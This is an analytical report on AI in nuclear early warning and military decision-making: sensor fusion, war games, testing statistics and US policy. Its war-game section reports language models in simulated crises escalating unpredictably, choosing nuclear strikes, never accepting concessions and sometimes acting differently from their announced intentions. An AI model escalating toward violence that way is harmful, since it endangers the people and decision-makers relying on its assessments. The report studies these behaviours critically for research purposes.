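### What four escapes can prove

Four false alarms without a nuclear launch are weak evidence that the safeguards work. If each had carried a 50 per cent chance of a mistaken launch, there would still have been a 6 per cent chance of all four passing without one. The sample is also biased, because if one had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. Other alarms may still be secret. The public learned only in 2012 of a minor one on 28 May 1980.

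The selection of cases can also exaggerate the danger. Historians write about the alarms that woke officials at night and leave out the thousands of routine conferences that ended quietly. But those routine cases do not show how officers would behave in a crisis. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that the American alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. As in the earlier calculation, a crisis raises the estimated probability of attack before any alarm sounds.

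Petrov's case is the hardest to interpret. His belief that an attack would involve more than five missiles was a sensible guess, but an enemy might have fired a few first to destroy command centres. It is also unclear whether a different report from him would have led to war. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations insisted that neither superpower would have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single source of data, but this official defence of the Soviet system does not prove how its leaders would have acted. Petrov probably kept an alarm from reaching frightened leaders, which was valuable even if they would have waited for radar confirmation.

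He also relied on knowledge that was not in the satellite data. Designers could give software a rule that small attacks are improbable, but an enemy who discovered the rule could exploit it.

### AI and early warning in 2025 and 2026

China is building a launch-on-warning system, which it calls "early warning counterstrike". According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars can probably confirm the alarm. The Department also believes China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles suited to this role. This doesn't show whether the missiles carry warheads in peacetime, but it makes the usual description of Chinese forces as slow to launch less reassuring.

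*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) warns that AI could weaken the check that independent sensors provide. Chinese researchers want to use machine learning to fuse data from many sensors into one verdict. Fusion can reduce the effect of noise and keep the system working when one sensor fails. But officers may no longer be able to tell which sensors support the verdict.

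A single figure that combines evidence from several sensors can hide signs of a false alarm. Suppose a satellite's data multiply the odds of an attack by 1,000, but a radar that should have detected the missiles by now has found nothing, which divides the odds by 10. Together they multiply the odds by 100, the same as if each sensor had multiplied them by 10. A faulty satellite would produce a strong alarm with no radar detection, but an officer who sees only the combined figure would miss this clue.

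Richter and Tom suggest that separate algorithms for each type of sensor would be a sign that China had kept the check. They rely mainly on published research and acknowledge that outsiders cannot be confident about Chinese procedures. The Chinese debate is more varied than it appears from the technical papers. In 2021 an expert writing in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation.

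American specialists see both uses and dangers for AI in nuclear warning. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 experts by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group. It lists better confidence in warnings among the opportunities, but also reports concern that a human in the loop may not be enough if AI corrupts the information that person receives. These findings are expert opinions and do not measure the performance of any warning system.

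The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports similarly mixed views from a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, who thought that AI could improve the analysis of surveillance data but that using it to combine early-warning data might increase the risk of error. One panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy. The Federation proposes that designers avoid systems that automatically shorten deliberation, and that agencies review a support tool again before using it for a riskier function. SIPRI is also concerned about the pace of AI-driven warfare.

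### Pledges of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Defense described this affirmation as the one exception to China's unwillingness to advance talks on reducing nuclear risks. The department named no later agreement that extended it.

The pledge covers the decision but not the warning on which a leader might base it. Suppose a president has five minutes to decide and sees only "attack under way, 98 per cent confidence". If the president then orders a launch, a human has made the decision, even if the figure came from a faulty satellite and the fused display hid the fault. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 went further by promising a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. Britain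 and France adopted similar wording that year. "Informing" could include early warning, but the word does not specify what that human must be able to check.

A system can also keep people involved while leaving them little to decide. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, which could order retaliation if nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership had failed. A few officers in a bunker would then launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to the missiles. Perimeter might have let leaders wait out a doubtful warning, because they could expect retaliation even if they died. But the officers would have had almost no way to check for an error, and a pledge to keep humans in control would not clearly forbid such a system.

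A stricter pledge could require commanders to see the satellite and radar reports separately, and to get confirmation from both before advising a launch. This requirement might mean giving up the option to launch on warning when a submarine-launched missile is minutes from the capital.

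## War games and simulated crises

Real nuclear alarms are rare and can't be rerun with a faster computer, but researchers can rerun an invented crisis in a war game. People play the leaders in most of these games, though researchers have recently also used large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. To measure the effect of speed, researchers would need to run the same crisis at different speeds. The published games mostly introduce AI into a crisis and record the outcome, although one set of simulations gave some of its crises a deadline.

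### A game with autonomous weapons

In a game for RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players used AI and autonomous systems in a simulated conflict. RAND reports that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much their systems could do without human approval. A ship that fires by itself makes a threat more believable because nobody has to decide to carry the threat out.

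RAND calls the report exploratory, and its findings come from a single game. Researchers would have to replay the same conflict with slower systems to learn whether speed caused the escalation. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate, though slower machines could have the same problem.

### The Hoover crisis games

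Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war gaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, runs each game many times with different players. In an interview with the institution, she described a three-year series on cyber attacks and nuclear command, with 580 players in about 115 teams. Cyber operations led to escalation by giving players misplaced confidence rather than by frightening them. A second game, with more than 200 players, examined how the structure of early-warning networks affects stability, but she was still writing up the results at the time of the interview.

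A third game concerned an AI weapon in a crisis between the United States and China. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams played senior officials advising the US president in 2026. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group near Taiwan, and the crews could not respond quickly enough to all the threats. A new AI system could run the group's defences and either decide by itself when to fire or leave that decision to a person. Letting it fire by itself made the group 25 to 30 per cent more effective, because it engaged targets faster.

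Each team first recommended how to use the system. The researchers chose at random whether to tell a team that the system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent of the time, and whether to describe its crew's training as basic or thorough. In the second round, whatever the team had advised, the president used the system and it killed Chinese fishermen. The team then had to respond to China, which was either seizing control of the waters around Taiwan or calling for calm.

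China's behaviour affected the teams' choices, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. Every team had the same fast system, so the game didn't vary the system's speed or whether teams had AI. It also had no version in which a human gunner killed the fishermen, so it can't show whether people respond differently to a machine's mistake than to a person's.

The result for accuracy is surprising, since the West Point cadets did respond to a claim that their adviser was well tested. The game may have had too few teams to detect an effect. If the teams split evenly, about 24 saw each accuracy figure. With groups of that size, a standard test would usually detect a difference if 30 per cent of teams in one group and 70 per cent in the other chose an action, but it would miss a difference between 30 and 50 per cent about seven times in ten.

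Schneider says that players generally distrusted the AI and wanted some human control, even if this made the defence less effective. She has also noticed that American players in her games tend to start by gathering intelligence and playing for time. This suggests that people might spend the time saved by a faster assessment on more checking, although players lose little by waiting in a game with fixed rounds. In the nuclear game, however, South American officers were more likely than NATO players to attack the opponent's nuclear forces early.

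The first-round choices in the Taiwan game did not affect the second round, so there was no chain of responses to speed up. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes an adapted version in which people playing China responded, turn by turn, to a human team and separately to an AI team. This version added an opponent that reacted, but it compared people with AI rather than a fast crisis with a slow one.

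### Language models in the Taiwan crisis

Lamparth and colleagues also gave their game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, three now-outdated OpenAI models. Each model wrote a discussion among six imaginary officials and then chose the team's actions. GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were no better at imitating the experts.

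The simulated officials rarely disagreed. Describing all of them as strict pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to their actions. Longer simulated discussions, however, generally led to more aggressive choices. This doesn't show that extra time would make real officials more aggressive, because a program writing more text is not equivalent to a person thinking for longer. The measure of aggression is also so broad that it includes gathering intelligence and preserving the status quo.

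### Escalation and the wording of instructions

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, had five language models run simulated countries. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The countries took one turn a day in every simulation, so the study did not vary the pace of decisions.

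In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of this work to see whether simple changes would reduce escalation. They ran each version ten times on one small model, Mistral-7B. Their escalation score gives −2 points for an action such as opening peace talks and up to 60 for a nuclear attack. With the original instructions, the average score was 6.37.

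Lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, from 1 to nearly 0 cut the score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks, although it added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800. The countries still became more aggressive over the 14 days, but by the last day their score was about 40 per cent lower than with the original instructions.

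Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a careful user can reduce escalation with little effort. But if 50 words can more than halve the escalation score, a careless user might raise it just as easily without noticing. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored well. A low temperature makes a model more predictable, but it can make the model repeat the same mistake.

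### A nuclear crisis played by newer models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. He ran 21 games, including one of each model against itself. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 verbal descriptions of actions that Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

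Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95 per cent). A game counted if either side reached a score of 450 or higher, where 450 stands for a limited nuclear strike. But the actions scored 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities. A game in which a model moved straight from conventional fighting to such a threat would therefore count as nuclear use even if neither side fired a nuclear weapon.

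This probably inflates the figure only slightly. Payne mentions three cases in which a state threatened a strategic attack without the full effects of nuclear war, apparently because neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. Even if none of those games included a strike, 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent, still would have. Some of those strikes may have been accidental, because the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level choice with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

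### Games with and without a deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won. Payne counted nuclear use in eight of the nine open-ended games and all twelve deadline games. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself and neither side went beyond mentioning nuclear weapons.

GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold far more often when games had a deadline, a change the overall figures don't show. It did so in one of its six open-ended games (counting each side of its game against itself separately) and in all eight with a deadline. The table gives the average score of each model's actions, on a scale where all-out conventional war scores 100.

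| Model | Average action, open-ended games | Average action, deadline games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 |

All-out nuclear war happened only in games with a deadline. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action, which the program's accident rule then raised to all-out war. Escalating also helped GPT-5.2 win. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline.

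These results suggest that a deadline can make a restrained player dangerous, but Payne could not separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The open-ended games were about alliances and changes in the balance of power. In one deadline scenario, each side was told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, each was told to consider "all options" to save its government. Payne mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when no deadline was enforced. This suggests that the deadline itself mattered, but it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison within the 21 games would be.

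The games also set deadlines in turns, so a model could reason as fully on its last turn as on its first, whereas an officer with a missile five minutes away cannot. The games therefore tested how models act when a loss is about to become final, which resembles the fear of losing by waiting that Schelling described. They did not test whether faster threat assessment would ease or worsen that fear.

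### Models, training or rules

None of Payne's models ever chose any of the eight available concessions. He finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules explain at least part of it. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side that fell far enough behind lost the game, so a country that conceded to save lives would have lost.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found further signs that a game's rules affect how models behave. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had models play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely. The countries avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. Telling the model playing that country to settle the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear attacks.

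League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the aims or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. Other researchers blame the escalation on the models' training texts, which contain much more about threats and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with a single model, changing only the aims and the way of choosing moves. This would help explain the escalation, but it would not measure the effect of speed.

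### Possible paths and real probabilities

A war game can reveal a path to war that planners had overlooked. In the Sigma games of 1964, senior American officials and officers played out a war in Vietnam. The games suggested that gradual escalation would be slow, expensive and ineffective, but Schneider points out that the players went on to recommend it. A game can therefore be right about a danger without changing what its players do. However, one successful prediction doesn't show how often war games are right.

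Simulations with language models are also useful for showing how much the instructions matter, because researchers can run hundreds of games and change one sentence of the instructions at a time. But the 95 per cent in Payne's study describes how the models behaved, not how likely a president is to use nuclear weapons. More games with the same models would measure that behaviour more precisely, but would not make the models any more like a president. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson describe, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game, apparently because it was repeating history.

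Human players are closer to real leaders, but they know that nobody will die. They also expect something to happen because the game is about a crisis, whereas real warning officers are used to false alarms.

Payne notes that nobody proposes to let a language model make nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to delegate a launch to AI, and that AI is more likely to contribute to a war through arms races, miscalculation and machine speed. If so, researchers should study how people act on a machine's assessment, because games played entirely by models leave that out.

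### The missing experiment

A better experiment would give human teams the same crisis and change only the warning they receive. For example, each team might have ten minutes to respond to a reported missile launch. The researchers could vary three features of the warning independently, with two versions of each, making eight combinations.

| Feature | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment time | The software reports after 30 seconds | The software reports after 5 minutes |
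| Warning quality | 1 report in 20 is wrong | 6 reports in 20 are wrong |
| Stated uncertainty | The screen shows only "attack" or "no attack" | The screen also shows the correct probability and each sensor's reading |

Because every team has ten minutes, teams with faster software have more time for checking. The researchers would record whether teams used the extra time to check, acted sooner or turned to other reports. In a separate set of games, they could cut the total to five minutes to simulate an opponent with faster missiles. That would help to settle whether faster assessment makes up for faster weapons, a question Messmer and SIPRI left open.

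Each team would need to see several reports, some of real attacks and some false alarms. Otherwise, a team that ignored every warning would appear to show good restraint. The stakes and wording of the crisis would have to stay the same when the timing changed, unlike in Payne's games. The opponent should also react to the team's precautions.

AI agents could play the opponent cheaply and in the same way each time. *Snow Globe* (2025), an article on the CIA's website, describes a war game that paired six human players with AI agents, each assigned a temperament. Researchers would have to check that the agents behaved according to their temperaments, because the older models in the Taiwan game did not.

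If 40 per cent of teams escalated after a false alarm with one setting and 20 per cent with the other, the experiment would need about 160 teams, or 20 for each combination, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With five people to a team, that is 800 players, compared with 580 in Hoover's three-year series. Testing whether speed helps only when the warning is good would take about four times as many teams if that effect were equally large. Researchers could reduce the number by having each team play several crises, although teams might then grow more cautious after their first mistake.

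## What testing can show before a system is used

Armed forces have to test a warning system with its crew before relying on them, because war games cannot show how well that particular system and crew will perform together.

An undiscovered fault does more damage in a fast system than in a slow one. A wrong label reaches the commander sooner, and the commander may act before anyone questions it. Software also repeats the mistake in every similar case. For example, a fault might affect one contact in 50 and take half an hour to discover. Staff who assess ten contacts an hour would probably make no errors in that time, while software that assesses 1,000 an hour would make about ten. Every ship in the fleet that runs the same software will have the same fault.

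### What a test should measure

A useful test measures the time from first detection to action, including approval and communications. Crews should work both with and without the tool, in random order, so that improvement from practice isn't mistaken for an effect of the tool. Testers should also record how crews use any time saved.

Testers can easily underestimate false alarms if an exercise contains too many attackers. With 500 attackers and 500 harmless contacts, the system from the earlier examples would raise 495 correct alarms and five false ones. About 99 per cent of its alarms would be right, compared with about 1 per cent at sea. Testers can correct the exercise figure with Bayes' rule, but the rule doesn't show how a crew would behave on patrol. A crew might start ignoring alarms there, but it has no reason to do so in an exercise where only one alarm in 100 is false.

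Calibration is hardest to check when a system reports near certainty. If a system labels 100 contacts "99 per cent hostile", it should be wrong about once. But in about a fifth of such tests, a system that was right only 97 per cent of the time would also make no more than one error.

Testers should report results for unfamiliar and deceptive inputs separately, because good results on routine inputs can hide failures on the others. The best way to produce deceptive inputs is to have people try to fool the system, changing their methods after each attempt. Specialists must then examine the output, because non-specialists can miss errors as subtle as those in DASH-2.

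The crew's ability to catch errors needs its own test, using the real display and realistic deadlines. Planted errors must be rare, or the crew will check more carefully than it would on duty. If one assessment in 100 contains a planted error, a test with 40 planted errors requires 4,000 assessments, or 200 shifts of 20 assessments each. Even then, a crew that catches 36 of the 40 could have a true success rate from about 76 to 97 per cent.

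The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, lists human-machine teaming, unexpected behaviour and "calibrated trust" among the areas where testing is critical. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its performance justifies. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* that testers should involve users throughout a system's life and adapt their methods to systems that need monitoring after deployment.

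### How many trials a rare error needs

A system that passes every trial may still fail later. If it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If the rate were higher, the system would pass all 300 less than one time in 20. But testers can't tell from a perfect score whether a system is excellent or only fairly good. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 300.

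| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The right target failure rate depends on how many chances the system will have to fail. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100 misidentified aircraft in a million opportunities, and Patriot batteries may have had more than a million in 2003.

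Repeating the same scenario provides less evidence than running the same number of different scenarios. If testers run ten scenarios 30 times each, and the system always gives the same answer in a given scenario, they have ten independent trials instead of 300. A perfect score would then rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent.

Testing the software and the crew separately can require fewer trials than testing them together. If the software is wrong in at most 1 in 1,000 assessments, and the crew misses at most 24 per cent of its errors, then at most about 1 in 4,200 assessments contains an uncaught error. Showing this takes 3,000 error-free trials of the software and the 4,000 crew assessments described above. Testing both together would take about 12,700 trials without an uncaught error. Separate testing works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones.

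### Too few real attacks

Armed forces can collect some of these trials by running new software in "shadow mode", in which it assesses real contacts but nobody acts on its output. A ship that tracks 1,000 contacts a day would collect 30,000 trials in a month. Almost all the contacts would be harmless, so this is a good way to measure how often the software raises false alarms in peacetime. The rate may be different in a crisis, when more military aircraft may be flying and an enemy may be jamming the radar.

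Shadow mode reveals much less about missed attacks. If one contact in 10,000 is an attacker, a month's data would include about three. Showing that the software misses fewer than 1 per cent of attackers would require it to detect about 300 without missing one, and the ship would take more than eight years to encounter that many. A nuclear warning system could run for decades without recording a real attack.

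Simulation can supply the missing attacks. Testers can vary a missile's speed, path and timing thousands of times, and put crews under pressure without endangering anyone. But 30,000 runs without a failure, which appear to rule out a failure rate as high as 1 in 10,000, are evidence only about the situations the simulator includes. If it leaves out 1 per cent of real situations, and the software fails in half of those, the true failure rate is at least 1 in 200, which is 50 times higher.

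A simulation is likely to omit things that nobody has thought of. Before 1960 the designers of a missile-warning radar might not have simulated echoes from the moon, and the unusual atmosphere that misled the Vincennes's crew would also have been easy to leave out. Live tests can reveal some omissions. Recordings from past operations preserve real sensor noise, but the enemy in them can't react to what the defender does.

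*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining tests with different levels of realism. It also points out that many methods for testing AI suit defence programmes poorly, because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. This separation makes testers less likely to share the developer's optimism, but it can leave them without access to the training data.

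### American testing rules

The Pentagon distinguishes developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its technical specifications, from operational testing, which concentrates on tactics and how forces will use the system, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) provides procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

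The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon system it covers, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour. After the first operational tests, they must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. The armed service that owns the system must also watch for changes in the system's operating environment that call for new tests.

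The directive requires tests to give "sufficient confidence" that the system will work as expected and is robust enough to minimise failures, but it sets no maximum failure rate. Although a single limit would make little sense for both a jammer and a missile battery, without one a programme can declare success after very few trials. The directive makes the Pentagon's research and engineering chief responsible for setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

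Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Before giving the second approval, the officials must verify that tests have covered realistic conditions, that crews can understand the controls and that someone will monitor the system. Defences against sudden or mass attacks on ships and bases are exempt from both approvals if an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment, such as missiles. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit this exemption. Exempt systems must still be tested.

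The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in an urgent case. The separate duty to test still applies, but the waiver removes the step where senior officials check that the testing took place.

Threat-assessment software may fall outside the directive. The directive covers software that finds and ranks targets as part of a weapon system, even if an operator makes the final selection. But it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which could include a program that sends warnings to a headquarters. A false warning from that program might do more harm than a fault in a single gun. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the software linking sensors to weapons should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says it is unclear how the directive classifies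 AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. Under Directive 3000.09, this office sets standards for operational tests and for collecting data once a system is in use. The cut leaves fewer independent officials to examine tests, though not necessarily fewer tests, because the armed services conduct many of them.

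In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon promised an "AI-first" force and treated slow adoption as a greater risk than AI that does not fully behave as intended. It also ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that this order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. The order could also weaken testing, because a supplier that had tested a model only for sorting documents would find it harder to rule out its use for ranking threats.

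The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed in June, calls for both rapid adoption and rigorous testing. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but doesn't define which barriers are unnecessary. It also orders defence and intelligence officials to submit standard test methods within 120 days, though the methods may remain secret. Publishing them would let outsiders judge whether the tests were demanding enough, but it could also help an enemy find flaws the tests miss.

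The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published its analysis. Annual reviews could keep the rules up to date with the technology, although a system that takes years to develop might have to meet several versions of them.

Congress's audit office, GAO, reported in October 2026 on how closely projects follow the Pentagon's existing principles for responsible AI. It surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the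 whole programme, and some were at an early stage. The division that helps to teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

NATO revised its policy on military AI in July 2024. The policy's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. They do not specify how well a system must perform, so two allies could both comply while accepting very different false-alarm rates.

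### Fielding a system early

Supporters of early fielding argue that testing can also lead to deaths, because soldiers go without a useful defence while it continues. Hegseth made the general case when he announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September 2026: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), describes plans to connect operators, developers and manufacturers in a process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reported in November on a memo intended to reform the lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons.

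Early use also reveals faults that no tester imagined, because the crew is tired and facing a real enemy. Engineers can correct the software within days if they hear about the problem.

If a fault is left to be found in use, people may die before anyone finds it, and some faults stay hidden even then. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If nobody inspects the site after a strike, the software's mistake may go into the records as a success. Forces that don't monitor their systems cannot count on learning from use. Finding a fault is also not enough if crews' training doesn't cover it, as with Patriot's classification errors.

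Whether to test a system before using it depends on how much harm the delay would do and how much harm an undiscovered fault could do. Suppose a counter-drone gun would save four lives a month, so that a three-month test would mean 12 more deaths. The gun has a 20 per cent chance of a serious fault, and the test would find that fault 80 per cent of the time. If the fault would kill 30 people before anyone corrected it, testing would save 4.8 lives on average, fewer than the 12 lost to the delay, and the army should field the gun at once. Near an airport, where the same fault could bring down an airliner carrying 200 people, testing would save 32 lives on average and be worth the delay.

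The case for early fielding is strongest for short-range defences against drones in a war already under way. A unit that faces ten drones a night will see 300 real attacks in a month, enough to learn how often the system misses. Mistakes are usually visible, and a wasted burst of gunfire over an empty field does little harm. The case also holds for planning aids if staff have time to check each plan and the developers receive a record of the errors.

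It is weaker for software that selects targets for bombing, because the errors can kill civilians and may never be discovered. It is also weaker for long-range air defence near civilian traffic. A force could still introduce these systems in stages, first in shadow mode, then to give advice that the crew must confirm independently, and only later with authority to fire in an emergency.

Deployment criteria can set the limits for each stage. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, discusses these criteria in *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) and asks commanders to consider a system's scope, its data and how people will interact with it. Scope matters because test results from one setting may not hold in another. A system that passed its tests on the open ocean should not automatically receive the same authority in the Persian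 Gulf, where there are more airliners and the crew has less time to check.

Learning about a system by using it is hardest to justify in nuclear early warning. Years of service can reveal false alarms, but without real attacks they cannot show how often the system would miss one, and a single false alarm could be catastrophic if a government acted on it. New software could run beside the existing system for years and help officers find faulty sensors, but even a perfect record would not show how it would perform during an attack.
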